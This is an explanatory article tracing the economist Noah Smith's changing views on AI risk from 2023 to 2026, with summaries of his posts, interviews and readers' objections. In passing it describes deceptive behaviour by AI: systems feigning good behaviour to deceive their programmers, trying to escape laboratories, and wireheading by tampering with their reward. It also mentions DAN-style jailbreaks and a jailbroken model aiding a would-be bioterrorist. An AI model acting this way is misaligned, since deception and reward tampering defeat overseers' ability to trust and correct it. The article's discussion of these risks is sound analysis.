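# How Noah Smith's views on AI risk changed from 2023 to 2026

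## Noah Smith and the kinds of AI risk he writes about

Noah Smith is an American economist who writes Noahpinion, a newsletter about economics, technology and politics. Since early 2023 he has also written about whether artificial intelligence could destroy or displace humanity. In *LLMs are not going to destroy the human race* (Smith, 2023), he argued that the language models of the time had no plausible way to wipe out humanity. In December 2025 he wrote that even an AI far more capable than people would probably live peacefully alongside them. Two months later he wrote that humanity's future was mostly outside its control, and within days that he had become much more worried about AI enabling a catastrophe.

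### Smith and his readers

Smith comes from Texas. He was a physics student as an undergraduate and spent three years in Japan before he took up a doctorate in economics at the University of Michigan. He then taught finance as an assistant professor at Stony Brook University and wrote a column for Bloomberg Opinion, which he left in late 2021 to work on the newsletter full time. Smith, in *So, what is Noahpinion anyway?*, calls himself a "pretty standard center-left liberal" and the newsletter "explicitly a techno-optimist blog". By that he means that new technology will matter more than most people realize and will usually, though not always, leave humanity better off. He lives in San Francisco with pet rabbits, which turn up in his posts on AI as examples of an animal that depends on a smarter one. (The University of Washington has a professor named Noah A. Smith who does research on language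 AI. He is a different person.)

Smith's newsletter, *Noahpinion*, is one of the most popular on Substack. Liron Shapira, who interviewed Smith in spring 2026, put its readership at 441,000 subscribers. Sidestack, a directory of Substack newsletters, lists more than 450,000 free subscribers and more than 10,000 paying ones, so only a small share of his audience pays for his paywalled posts.

Smith does not work in AI. Smith (2025), in *My thoughts on AI safety*, wrote that he had never expected to have a productive discussion of the subject and did not feel he had much to add to it. He had also been a public skeptic, describing himself in 2023 as "very anti-doomer in general". When his posts became more pessimistic in February 2026, a number of readers wrote to ask what had changed his mind. Shapira, in *This Top Economist's P(Doom) Just Shot Up 10x!*, called the change "breaking news" because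 prominent intellectuals rarely revise their views on AI risk in public. Shapira is not a neutral judge, since he hosts Doom Debates, an interview series meant to make people aware of "imminent extinction from AGI", and puts his own estimate of doom at about fifty percent. The questions from Smith's readers are probably better evidence that people noticed the change.

Smith told Shapira that when he talks to people in Washington, they first ask whether he is "with the Yudkowsky people". Eliezer Yudkowsky is the writer and researcher best known for arguing that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. Officials who have tired of him may listen to an economist who likes technology. But Smith has no special knowledge of how AI systems work inside, and he says he is not an expert in biology, even though engineered viruses became his main fear. His change of mind shows how a well-read generalist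 responded to three years of AI news, and is not an independent measurement of the danger.

### The alarm after ChatGPT

OpenAI released its chatbot, ChatGPT, in late November 2022. It had a million users within five days and a hundred million a month within two months, according to Halpern (2023) in *The Year A.I. Ate the Internet*. Google released its own chatbot, Bard, and Microsoft built OpenAI's model into its Bing search engine. Users soon found ways to talk ChatGPT out of its restraints. In *Should GPT exist?*, a blog post of February 2023, Aaronson described how a user could tell ChatGPT that it was in "DAN mode", for Do Anything Now, and it would then explain why shoplifting is awesome. Some people reasoned from such tricks that if OpenAI could not hold this model to its rules, it had little hope of controlling far more capable successors. In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the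 pioneers of modern AI, left Google over fears about safety. Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever, the three most cited living scientists in the field, also signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, later described 2023 and 2024 as the peak of worry about AI and complained that some of the least sensible voices had risen to the top in those years. He observed that by 2025–2026 the opportunities of AI, more than its risks, were driving many political decisions.

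Smith's 2023 post dates from the first months of this alarm, before Hinton's departure.

### The posts and interviews

Smith's position over the following three and a half years has to be pieced together from newsletter posts and recorded conversations. These are the main ones:

- March 2023: *LLMs are not going to destroy the human race*
- 15 December 2025: *My thoughts on AI safety* (partly behind a paywall)
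- December 2025: first interview with Shapira on Doom Debates
- 13 February 2026: *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth* (partly behind a paywall)
- February 2026, a few days later: *Updated thoughts on AI risk*
- By April 2026: interview on the economics podcast Justified Posteriors, Benzell and Fradkin's *Noah Smith on Blogging, AI Economics, and Elite Overproduction*
- Spring 2026: second interview with Shapira
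- 28 August 2026: *Here’s how we’re all going to die* (partly behind a paywall)
- 14 September 2026: *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*
- 20 November 2026: *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*
- 4 December 2026: *AI biosecurity*, with the writer Ramez Naam

The paywall matters most for the posts of 15 December 2025 and 13 February 2026, because readers compared these two when they decided that Smith had changed his mind. The free part of the December post is an introduction that ends just after Smith promises to explain why he is not very afraid that superintelligent AI will destroy humanity, and then what does scare him about AI. The free part of the February post is longer and argues that AI is overtaking human intelligence, but it stops before he says much about what will happen to people afterward. Some of the content of both posts is therefore public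 only through Smith's later summaries, mainly the one in *Updated thoughts on AI risk*.

Those summaries call for a little caution because Smith wrote them for readers who had noticed a contradiction, which gave him a reason to stress whatever made the two posts consistent. The first Doom Debates interview is a partial check on the December post, since it is from the same month and covers some of the same topics. As Shapira recalled it, he and Smith disagreed over whether an AI that nobody had programmed to be good would make itself good, or at least harmless, and over whether humans would still have well-paid jobs once AI had far surpassed them.

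### Basic terms

A *large language model* (LLM) is an AI system that learns from text to predict and produce language, including computer code. A *chatbot* is a program that lets people converse with an LLM. ChatGPT is a chatbot, and the GPT models that write its replies are LLMs. People often use the two terms interchangeably, as Smith did in 2023. In *Updated thoughts on AI risk* he distinguishes them, describing the chatbot as a user interface and the LLM as an underlying technology that can do much more than chat.

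An *AI agent* is a system that carries out a task over many steps, using software tools, with little human input. In his post of 13 February, Smith describes one as a program that "keeps applying AI over and over until a task is complete". If someone wants a website, a chatbot can explain how to build one or supply code to copy. An agent can write the files, run them, read the error messages, fix the faults and put the site online while the person does something else.

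*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that humans can. The boundary is vague. Smith pointed out in 2023 that people usually define AGI by listing abilities such as reasoning, planning and learning, and then argue about what those words really mean. *Superintelligence*, or ASI, is AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) use a slightly stricter definition. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) defines ASI as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including economic and military ones. Smith often calls superintelligence a "machine god" or "godlike" AI.

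*Alignment* means making an AI system pursue the goals that its makers or users intend. The term is ambiguous when makers and users want different things. For example, a company may train its model to refuse any request for help with a biological weapon, and a user may *jailbreak* the model, which means getting around those safeguards. If the model then helps with the weapon, it does what the user intends but not what the company intends. In *Here’s how we’re all going to die*, Smith calls such a model "well-aligned", in quotation marks, because it does exactly what the user tells it, though people who work on AI safety would hardly count that as success.

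*P(doom)* is a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. These estimates are hard to compare because people count different catastrophes over different periods. Bensinger and colleagues quote two remarks by Hinton, one suggesting a ten percent chance that AI wipes out humanity within twenty years, and another from April 2024 putting the "existential threat" above fifty percent. Surveys have a similar problem. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, more than half of whom saw at least a ten percent chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". A researcher who expected everyone to die and one who expected humans to live on without any power could have given the same answer. Smith's figure of roughly ten percent, from spring 2026, covers both extinction and a collapse of civilization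 that leaves survivors.

### Four outcomes

Job loss is the mildest outcome discussed in these debates. If a company dismisses its programmers because AI agents write its software more cheaply, the programmers may suffer badly, but people still own the company, pass the laws and decide what to do about unemployment. Smith has written about AI and work separately, and job loss plays little part in his fears of catastrophe.

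*Disempowerment* goes further, in that humans survive but no longer decide what happens to their civilization. Smith's example comes from Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, in which AIs run society and look after a human population that has become mostly useless. Life in the Culture is pleasant, but disempowered humans could be miserable if whoever or whatever held power cared less about their welfare than Banks's AIs do.

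*Civilizational collapse* is the breakdown of organized society in which some people survive. An engineered epidemic might kill so many people that governments fall and nobody runs the power stations or delivers food. In his second interview with Shapira, Smith mentioned smallpox among Native Americans and the Black Death as historical comparisons. He would not guess whether the survivors of a modern collapse could rebuild. He said people argue over whether the fossil fuels and metals are still in the right places to restart industrial civilization.

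Extinction means that no humans survive. In the version familiar from the *Terminator* films, machines set out to exterminate humanity. Smith noted that to do this without ruining its own prospects, an AI would first need to control everything it depends on, including mines, chip factories and the plants that build robots.

The phrase *existential risk* covers more than one of these categories. It usually means extinction or any other permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, so it includes a collapse from which the survivors never recover and may include permanent disempowerment. Smith uses it more narrowly. In *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, he applies it to risks that would kill people, which he contrasts with a future that leaves them "comfortably impotent". He can therefore regard disempowerment as inevitable and still think humanity will probably be fine. Readers who count disempowerment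 as doom will find him much more pessimistic than he considers himself.

### Two sources of danger

An AI could cause a disaster by acting on goals of its own, which is the danger MIRI is concerned with. Bensinger and colleagues hold that a superintelligence would very likely pursue the wrong goals, and that with anything like present methods the expected result is human extinction. No one has to intend harm, because well-meaning developers may fail to give the system the goals they had in mind.

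A disaster could also start with a person who wants to do harm and has an AI that obeys. Smith's post of 28 August 2026 opens with an angry sixteen-year-old who asks a jailbroken model to design viruses and find a laboratory that will mail them to him. The model follows his instructions and has no hostile goals of its own. Making AI more obedient would not prevent this, so the defenses have to be safeguards that are hard to remove or laboratories that check what they are making and for whom.

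Misuse of this sort need not cause mass death. A reader who commented on *Updated thoughts on AI risk* worried that once obedient AI systems ran much of the economy and the armed forces, the head of an AI company could use them to seize power. That person would then have disempowered most of humanity without the machines rebelling.

Some cases fall between the two. Smith told Shapira that he thinks the second most likely cause of catastrophe is an agent that misunderstands a human instruction and accidentally does something disastrous. Nobody in that scenario intends harm, and the agent has no purpose beyond the task it thinks it was given. It is still a failure of alignment, because the agent does not do what its user meant.

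## Early 2023: why chatbots could not end humanity

Smith must have published *LLMs are not going to destroy the human race* on or very shortly before 8 March 2023, because readers were commenting on it that day. ChatGPT was a little over three months old, and OpenAI would release its next model, GPT-4, about a week later. Smith had in mind ChatGPT and Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which some users had recently provoked into talking like a villain.

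The post, subtitled "It's just a chatbot, dude", is partly a joke. Smith said he wrote it because it was fun and because he was right. He thought exaggerated risks distract people from real ones, but this didn't bother him much here because he believed very few people expected chatbots to kill everyone. If anything slowed AI down, he expected it to be complaints about algorithmic racism, not fear of extinction.

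Smith was making a serious argument despite the jokes. He held that LLMs are not AGI, so fears about AGI do not automatically apply to them. He then listed the ways humanity might end and argued that an LLM could not plausibly cause any of them.

### The scenario he opposed

Yudkowsky was the most prominent of the people Smith was answering. His essay *AGI Ruin* (2022) describes how a sufficiently intelligent AI might kill everyone. The AI gets access to the internet and emails DNA sequences to a company that makes proteins to order. It bribes or persuades someone who doesn't know an AI is involved to mix the proteins together. The mixture forms a microscopic factory, which builds tiny self-copying machines that spread through the atmosphere, enter people's blood and strike everywhere at once. Yudkowsky called this a lower bound, since an AI much smarter than he is could presumably think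 of something better.

Smith quoted a cruder variant in which a group of AIs steals millions of dollars from banks, tricks a laboratory into making a super bacterium and pays someone to release it, killing half of humanity. He answered that no existing AI could do most of this. An LLM could not operate a banking system or disguise its internet address unless engineers built and trained it specifically to do so.

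This was a fair point about the AI of March 2023, but it does not contradict Yudkowsky, who was describing what a far more capable system would do. Smith acknowledged near the start of the post that Yudkowsky would not call OpenAI's products at the time the superintelligences that will destroy humanity. Their real disagreement was over whether those products brought such a system any closer, which Smith doubted.

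### Why fluent talk proves little

Smith thought people had arrived at the idea of AGI by imagining a program that could do everything humans do, but better. It was then natural to test the program as people test each other, by having a conversation. This works fairly well on humans because someone who talks sensibly can usually also distinguish fact from fiction and look after their own long-term interests. An LLM can talk well without having those other abilities. Smith compared it to the old gag in which a fake hand pokes out of a sleeve and everyone assumes there is an arm inside.

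Smith's evidence was that LLMs could not do physics, play Go or make art, and that people who wanted an AI to do those things had to bring in engineers to build a different model. He accepted that engineers might one day combine many specialized programs, with a good method for choosing among them, and that the result might be AGI. But he said that LLMs by themselves "just talk like a human".

Smith also thought chatbots lacked autonomy. In his view, humans seem to act spontaneously because they constantly receive input, such as sights, sounds, other people's remarks and their own thoughts. An LLM received only text, and only when a person sent it some. Leaving one running all the time would be expensive, and he could not see what it would do except produce more text.

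In an update to the post, Smith said that the essayist Rohit Krishnan had expressed the same ideas much better. One of Krishnan's essays from this period, *Artificial General Intelligence and how (much) to worry about it*, also describes ChatGPT as "entirely reactive". It models AI risk on the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable alien civilizations by multiplying a series of factors. Krishnan multiplies nine probabilities, including those that an AI is really intelligent, has its own goals, can act in the world, escapes control, improves itself and deceives people. If each probability were fifty percent, the product would be about 0.2 percent. This reassuringly low figure assumes that the conditions are independent, but several of them probably go together. An AI that has its own goals and can improve itself is more likely to learn to deceive, so the later probabilities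 should be a good deal higher once the earlier conditions hold.

Others doubted that an AI needs anything like an inner self to be dangerous. *Half-Baked Thoughts On Whether We Should Fear AI* (2023), a post on the blog Crooked Timber, asks why a "statistics-based mimic" would have stable desires at all, and gives the usual reply, "agent is as agent does". If a program imitates someone pursuing a plan and carries out the steps, the effects are the same whether or not it wants anything. The post does not fully endorse this reply, but it shows that Smith's observation about autonomy had to be about what LLMs could do, because a claim about their inner nature would not have settled much.

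### Six ways for humanity to end

Smith listed six ways the human race could die within a fairly short time:

- nuclear war
- bioweapons
- other catastrophic weapons or events, such as an asteroid strike
- mass suicide
- extermination by robots
- a major environmental catastrophe

Smith asked what it would mean to give an LLM control of nuclear weapons. An officer with the launch codes would have to ask Bing whether to fire and then follow its answer. Smith thought humans that foolish were far more likely to launch the missiles on their own. If a military did let a machine decide, he thought it would almost certainly use a program that took in numbers, not one that generated text. He considered such a program a risk worth worrying about, but didn't think LLMs increased that risk.

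A reader pointed out that an AI might cause a nuclear war without controlling any weapons. The reader agreed that hackers probably could not launch a missile directly, since the systems are likely to be isolated from outside networks and run by human operators. But hackers might feed false data to a country's early-warning system and convince its leaders that an attack was under way. As a precedent, the reader cited Operation Orchard, an Israeli air raid in which, by the reader's account, the attackers took over Syrian air defenses and hid the raid from them. Smith's argument does not cover this case, because the AI would only need to break into computers, and humans would launch the missiles. No LLM of early 2023 was close to good enough at hacking to do this.

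Smith dismissed robots for a similar reason. Robots do not act by reading text, he wrote, unless someone builds them in a very silly way, so an LLM can tell a human to do things but cannot tell a robot. This claim was already wrong when he made it, because researchers had connected LLMs to robots. Readers sent him examples. In 2022 Google had demonstrated SayCan, in which an LLM let a robot follow high-level commands, and Microsoft researchers had recently used ChatGPT to write control code for a real drone. Google had also released PaLM-E, a language model that takes in images and can direct a robot, two days before one of the comments. A reader explained why the design is not silly. A camera's picture is turned into a written description, the LLM proposes a next step in words, and the robot's motors carry it out. Smith was right that these robots threatened nobody, since they were laboratory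 machines that could barely clear a table.

**Weapons knowledge.** Smith thought an LLM could probably teach terrorists or hostile governments how to make biological and other weapons. He even hoped terrorists would try, because chatbots made up so much that the terrorists would waste their resources or blow themselves up. He argued that any correct instructions must have come from the web, books or papers, where a determined search would have found them anyway. The LLM was therefore acting as a search engine, and good search engines already existed. It might halve the time a terrorist spent looking, but Smith did not believe this would affect existential risk.

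The argument depends heavily on the word "determined". A search engine returns documents, but the user still has to understand them, notice which ones are wrong and work out why an experiment failed. If few people have both that skill and the wish to kill millions, a program that supplies the skill could matter a lot, even if every fact it gives is in a library. Smith also assumed that an LLM can only repeat what someone has written down. A model that could design something new would do more than a search engine, and by 2026 that possibility had become his main fear. His readers disagreed about how close it was. One argued that nobody, however intelligent, could design a world-destroying germ by thought alone, because it would take a long series of experiments that would arouse suspicion. Another replied that the smallpox genome is already public.

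**Persuasion.** The remaining possibility was that LLMs might talk people into destroying themselves through war, terrorism, mass suicide or ruin of the environment. Smith called this unlikely but "technically possible". He objected that humans already do this to each other through cults, drugs, charismatic despots and social media. He argued that if the safeguards on nuclear weapons or dangerous germs can fail because one person listens to a bad influence, they will eventually fail with or without AI. He concluded that people should make those safeguards robust to human craziness and error rather than try to slow AI down.

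The recommendation is sensible, but the reasoning ignores how soon disaster would come. If, for illustration, the chance that someone talks the wrong person into a catastrophe is one in a thousand each year, the risk over a century is about ten percent. If persuasive machines raise the yearly chance to one in a hundred, the risk over a century is about 63 percent. Disaster is certain in the long run in both cases if nobody fixes the safeguards, as Smith argues, but people have much longer to fix them in the first case. He ended the post by saying that if something that can only talk destroys humanity, "we were never going to make it anyway", but that does not follow if the talking brings the disaster forward by several hundred years.

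### Whether small harms would come first

Smith also argued that for a rogue LLM to destroy humanity by persuading people to do terrible things, this would have to be among the very first bad things it talked anyone into. If it first told people to bet all their money on GameStop or cut off a leg, organizations would hear about it and be on their guard. He thought everyone already knew that chatbots say false things and can quickly start acting evil, so it would not take much imagination to guard against one that did so unprompted.

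This is a good argument about the chatbots of 2023, which made mistakes constantly and in public. Bing's outbursts were in the news within days. The argument is weaker for a terrorist who quietly uses an LLM, because his first visible act might be the attack.

Yudkowsky thinks it would also fail against a much more intelligent AI. In the edition of his essay on MIRI's website, he accepts that people can learn a great deal from weaker systems whose failures do not kill them, but he argues that some problems may appear only once a system is dangerous. A strong system might find it useful to look well-behaved to deceive its programmers, which a weak one cannot do. Nor would a system be tempted to kill and replace its programmers until it had a real chance of succeeding. People would therefore face a kind of failure that weaker systems had not prepared them for, and they would have no second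 attempt.

The weight this deserves depends on how suddenly AI becomes able to hide its intentions. If the ability develops gradually, there should be a period when systems try to deceive people and do it badly, which would provide Smith's early warnings. Yudkowsky acknowledges in his essay that researchers might try to cause such problems early in order to study them, but he doubts that they would correctly foresee all the dangerous ones. Smith did not discuss the question in 2023 because he was writing about AIs that he thought had no intentions to hide.

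### What Smith conceded

Smith's title makes a broader claim than his argument supports. He wrote that AGI might eventually exist and "might indeed kill us all", and that engineers might be able to give an AI many senses and have it think all the time. In the closing paragraph, he granted that an autonomous AI with many functions might be able to destroy humanity even if it fell short of AGI. He thought LLMs were neither AGI nor that kind of AI, and that nobody knew how to make them autonomous.

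He was therefore defending the fairly narrow claim that a program that only produces text, and only when a person asks, could not end the human race. Readers worried about what AI companies would build over the following decade would have found little reassurance in the post beyond Smith's doubt that LLMs were leading to the systems they feared.

### Readers' objections

Many commenters told Smith he had refuted something nobody believed. One called it a strawman, saying that basically no one working on AI safety thought LLMs were going to destroy the world. This reader saw LLMs as a milestone on the way to more powerful AI and thought they might attract more investment in it. Another said LLMs worried safety researchers because progress was rapid, companies were taking risks to keep up with one another, and even the makers had trouble controlling what their systems did. A third asked whether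 people were supposed to start worrying about AGI only after someone had invented it.

The fears published at the time mostly support these readers. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* is about AI that can do science and engineering, and predicts that such an AI would outperform humans by a wide margin very soon after anyone builds it. Yudkowsky warned about "building a superhumanly smart AI" in a *Time* essay of 29 March 2023, quoted in *When It Comes to AI, Think Protopia, Not Dystopia or Utopia*. Also in March, more than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders asked AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for six months (Goudarzi, 2023). One of their concerns was that existing models could lead to superintelligent ones (Fortune, 2023). Smith had described the outcry as coming from "a few folks in and around the tech industry", and by the end of May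 the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction.

Smith replied to some of his critics in the comments. In one reply, which must be his because it refers to "my whole argument here", he said that LLMs are qualitatively different from AGI. He thought that calling them a step toward AGI wrongly assumes that intelligence is a single line, with LLMs not very far along it. In another reply, he said he knew that Yudkowsky and his colleagues were mainly concerned about AGI. He had written the post because he kept meeting people who were frightened by recent progress in LLMs and by "Evil Bing", and he thought it would be fun to calm them down. He was glad that someone was worrying about AGI but did not expect definite results, because AGI was still too much like science fiction for anyone to know what it would be like.

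The point about the single line is reasonable. A calculator beats every human at arithmetic, but that doesn't bring it any closer to writing a novel. Smith still needed some reason to think that LLMs were like calculators, and the evidence his readers brought up suggested otherwise. Language models had learned to translate without being trained specifically for it. DeepMind had built Gato, a single network that could chat, caption images, play Atari games and stack blocks with a robot arm. Gato was not especially good at most of these tasks, but DeepMind had not needed a separate team of engineers to build a separate model for each.

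One reader saw a problem in Smith's own account. Smith had said that engineers might reach AGI by stitching together many AI programs. If so, a program that handles language would surely be among the most useful pieces, and it is hard to see how a necessary piece would not be a step toward AGI. Smith does not seem to have answered this. His best defense was probably that he had only said it was unclear whether LLMs brought AGI closer.

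Another argument was that investment could bring AGI sooner, even if Smith was right about the technology. ChatGPT had shown investors that AI could earn a lot, and they were funding research of every kind, not only bigger chatbots. For this reason, one reader moved a "wild ass guess" for AGI from 2070 to 2050, while agreeing with Smith that general intelligence and agency were still big steps away. Another thought the money might delay AGI by drawing researchers into a dead end, and recalled that the AI pioneer Yann LeCun took this view.

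### Facts about 2023 and guesses about the future

Several of Smith's premises described the products people were using in March 2023, and most of these descriptions were accurate. ChatGPT waited for a prompt, could not open a bank account and often made things up. His mistake about robots did not affect the conclusion, since no robot of the time could have exterminated anyone. The post holds up well as an account of whether the chatbots that existed then could kill everybody.

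Other premises were predictions, although Smith phrased them in the present tense. He wrote that LLMs only talk, that nobody knew how to make them autonomous, and that one left running would just keep producing text. Each rests on the assumption that text stays on a screen. But a simple program can keep an LLM working without a person by sending its output back to it as the next prompt. The program can also run certain outputs as commands on a computer and return the results to the LLM as text. An LLM in this loop can operate whatever a computer operates, even though it still only takes in and produces text.

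Pieces of this already existed. Toolformer, a recent paper, described a language model that uses other software tools. A reader asked Smith how much of his post would change if some of those tools could write and run code. He replied that Toolformer was a step toward the "multi-functional AI" he had been talking about. That answer makes his claim about LLMs true by definition, because an LLM with tools then counts as a different sort of system, one he had already conceded might be dangerous. He had not considered how little it might take to turn an LLM into such a system.

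It turned out to be very short. Within weeks people were experimenting with AutoGPT, a program that runs an LLM in a loop of this kind. It did not work very well, and some people concluded that the LLM itself was holding it back. *AI #8*, an April 2023 issue of Zvi Mowshowitz's roundup of AI news, drew a comment that this was far too early to say, and that "Things Will Happen" once somebody put a billion dollars and the best engineers behind the idea. *AI #157* reports that by early 2026 the research group METR estimated that the LLM Claude Opus 4.6 could complete about half of software tasks that take a skilled person 14.5 hours, with an uncertainty range of 6 to 98 hours.

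One of Smith's readers had seen that companies would want AI that works alone because it is more useful than AI that somebody has to watch. Coding assistants would therefore tend to become research engineers, and homework helpers would become tutors and then teachers. This had already happened in finance, where trading programs act too fast for people to supervise and have occasionally caused a crash. But the reader thought the need for human oversight might delay the shift to autonomous AI for decades. Smith had mentioned the cost of keeping an LLM running but not what someone might earn by doing so, which is a surprising omission for an economist. In February 2026, Smith decided that he had probably been right about chatbots, but that his big mistake was not foreseeing what LLMs could do by writing code.

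## December 2025: why a superintelligence would probably leave humans alone

Between early 2023 and the end of 2025, Smith wrote about AI mostly as an economist interested in its effects on wages, growth and investment, and he was generally optimistic. In his 2024 post *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, he argued that people could still find well-paid work even if AI became better than humans at every task. The post is about employment, not survival, but it shows that when Smith considers two very unequal parties, he asks what each could gain by dealing with the other. He took much the same approach to superintelligence in December 2025.

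### Jobs when AI is better at everything

Smith's argument about jobs uses comparative advantage, a principle usually traced to the early nineteenth-century English economist David Ricardo. A person has a comparative advantage in a task if they give up less by doing it than others would, even if others are better at it. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still employs the secretary, because every hour she spends typing is an hour without surgery. In Smith's argument, AI is in the surgeon's position. Computing power used for one job is not available for another, and its owners will want to use it for whatever pays best.

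Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI running on one chip can spend an hour either doing $500 worth of drug research or giving ten French lessons. A human tutor can give one lesson an hour and can't do drug research. The AI teaches ten times as fast, but its owner gives up $50 of research for each lesson, so a tutor who charges $40 gets the work.

The most the tutor can charge per hour is *v*/*k*, where *v* is what the chip could earn in an hour at its best alternative job and *k* is how many hours of the tutor's work the chip can do in that time. Smith's optimism amounts to expecting *v* to be high because AI would always have something very valuable to do instead. But a higher *k* lowers the limit. If the AI learns to give a thousand lessons an hour and its research is worth no more than before, the tutor's limit falls from $50 to 50 cents. The tutor would still have work because of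 comparative advantage, but it might not pay a living wage.

The argument also depends on computing power staying scarce. If companies made so many chips that every worthwhile research project had all it could use, an extra hour on a chip would be worth almost nothing, and the AI would give the French lessons too. Smith was relying on a limit that applies to AI but not to people, who don't need chips to live.

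People and AI both need energy, land and raw materials. Second Thoughts, a blog about AI, considered this the real weakness in Smith's argument. It had also objected that humans would do worse work, cost more to deal with and struggle to adapt. A reader defended Smith on quality and cost, saying that customers will settle for the worse worker if the better one is astronomically expensive. That reply does not help when humans and AI need the same electricity. If an AI can earn $500 with the power that heats a tutor's house, its owner can outbid the tutor, who may be fully employed and still unable to pay the bill. Something similar happened to horses, which could still pull carts after trucks arrived but no longer earned enough to cover their feed and pasture.

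The reader suggested that the law might reserve some energy and computing power for humans. Second Thoughts answered that this would be a policy to protect people because comparative advantage had failed to. Its author later wrote that he had talked to Smith and that they "came to a meeting of the minds". Ricardo did not think his theory protected workers from machines. In The Ringer's *The Case Against the AI Job Apocalypse* (2026), a speaker recalls that Ricardo feared the Industrial Revolution could be bad for most people. The fear did not come true, but a 1989 paper by the economist Paul Samuelson, "Ricardo Was Right", showed that technology could have this effect.

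A law that reserves electricity for humans works only if humans can enforce it. If superintelligent machines decide who gets the electricity, human welfare depends on what the machines want, which can't be worked out from the economics of trade. Smith took up this question in his December post.

### The Christmas party and the book

Smith wrote *My thoughts on AI safety* on 15 December 2025, after some people who work on AI safety drew him into a serious discussion at a Christmas party, against his better judgment. He was astonished that they found his ideas new and interesting, so he decided to write them up.

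Smith began by doubting that anyone could know what a superintelligence would do. He compared the attempt to ants five million years ago trying to predict what humans, who did not yet exist, would do to their anthills in 2025. The comparison is awkward for an optimist because humans destroy anthills whenever they want to build a road, even though they have no quarrel with ants. And if a superintelligence's behavior is unknowable, that counts against confident predictions of peace as much as those of doom.

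He was partly answering *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a New York Times bestseller that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at MIRI, had published that September. In *Will AI Kill Us All?*, an interview from the same month, Bateman and Soares (2025) discussed how the United States, China and other countries could together stop anyone from building superintelligence. Soares gave the basic argument on the podcast Clearer Thinking. He said that engineers grow a modern AI, rather like an organism, instead of crafting it piece by piece, and that it ends up doing things nobody asked for. They have very little ability to make it care about good things. Soares thinks such behavior can be almost cute while an AI is weak, as when one tries to escape from a laboratory and gets nowhere, but that it will be fatal if companies keep growing smarter AIs the same way.

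Smith took the book's thesis to be that because a superintelligence *might* kill everyone, humanity should make very sure nobody invents one. This reminded him of the science fiction writer Gregory Benford's line, "Never do anything for the first time." Smith argued that people can imagine a catastrophe from almost any technology. Nuclear weapons or synthetic biology might kill everyone, social media might make societies collapse, and video games might absorb people so much that they stop having children. He thought universal literacy and low child mortality may already have doomed humanity to shrink away, since educated people whose children survive tend to have few of them. If humans had been this cautious about agriculture, they would still be hunting and gathering. He granted that anyone who wanted absolute safety from a "superintelligent techno-god" should arrest whoever tried to build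 one, as the Turing police do in William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer*. But he thought this was a poor and boring way for an intelligent species to spend its time in the universe.

This would be a good answer to someone who opposed every technology with a conceivable risk, but Yudkowsky and Soares do not. They say on the book's website, in *Are you just pessimistic?*, that they are much keener than the average person on nuclear power, genetic engineering, biotechnology, nanotechnology and drug development. They also worry less than most people about nuclear war and the worst climate scenarios. They oppose superintelligence because they think death is the likely result, not because nobody can rule it out. Smith repeated the mistake in spring 2026, when he told Shapira that Yudkowsky goes from "there's no way to rule out" a murderous AI god to the conclusion that there will be one.

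The comparison with farming has another weakness. The first farmers could try it on one field. If the crop failed, they might return to hunting or starve, but the rest of humanity survived, and later farmers learned from such failures. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, nobody would be alive to learn from the first failure with a superintelligence. Forgoing superintelligence also wouldn't mean giving up on progress, since they expect humanity to have a wonderful future if it avoids wiping itself out.

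Smith seems to doubt that last part. His spring 2026 conversation with Benzell and Fradkin ends with a discussion of how humanity was "hitting a wall" and AI offered new hope. If birth rates keep falling and new ideas keep getting harder to find, doing without superintelligence has a downside too. Whether that justifies the risk of building it depends on how likely the AI is to kill people. A one-in-a-thousand chance might be worth taking to escape long stagnation, but hardly anyone would accept a 50% chance. Smith therefore needed to argue that the danger was small, as well as that every technology has dangers.

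The AI risk that did scare Smith in December was probably bioterrorism. In February 2026 he wrote that it was "still" at the top of his list of doomsday worries, which suggests it had been there for some time. But he told Shapira in spring that he had previously considered only superintelligence when thinking about P(doom). He may therefore have feared engineered plagues in December without properly including them in his estimate of the danger.

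### Why it would have little reason to kill

Smith made his case for coexistence in the paid part of the post, which begins under the heading "Stoner kids, Singapore, and French forests". He restated its core two months later in *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, where he considered an AI that controls everything it depends on and so could get rid of humans without endangering itself. He thought an AI that advanced would already have worked out that living alongside people and dealing with them for mutual benefit is a better "long-term bet" than wiping them out. He argued that more intelligent people and wealthier societies tend to be less violent, and he "sort of" expected smarter AI to follow the same pattern.

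Smith wrote that AI would probably become smart enough to get around physical defenses eventually. In his account, humans are safe because an AI would become wise enough not to kill them before it became powerful enough to do so. If it became powerful first, even by a few years, humans would have little protection.

Smith also told Shapira, more simply, that a superintelligence would have "so little reason to kill us". He imagined a computer god that was in some way fundamentally alien, and the arguments that it would probably kill people seemed to him "patently wrong". He also expected there to be many such gods.

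The French forests in the heading probably stand for the way rich societies stop destroying nature. Smith later said in the spring interview that early industrial countries cut down their forests and poured pesticides into the rivers, and that people later began to replant the trees and worry about insects and coral reefs. Singapore is harder to interpret, but it may be there as an example of a tiny country that became very rich through trade, without conquering anybody.

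The stoner comparison comes up again in the first Doom Debates interview, which runs for almost two hours. The chapter list in Play Podcasts' *Doom Debates!* includes seven minutes on "The 'Stoner AI' Theory", and Shapira discussed "Stoner AI" together with *wireheading* at a later question-and-answer session. Wireheading means getting a reward by tampering with the reward itself. Suppose engineers train an AI to maximize a score that goes up whenever it cures a disease. A very clever AI might find a way to set the score directly to the highest possible number. It would then have the maximum reward without curing anything, like a teenager who gets high on the sofa instead of looking for a job, and it would have no need to conquer the world.

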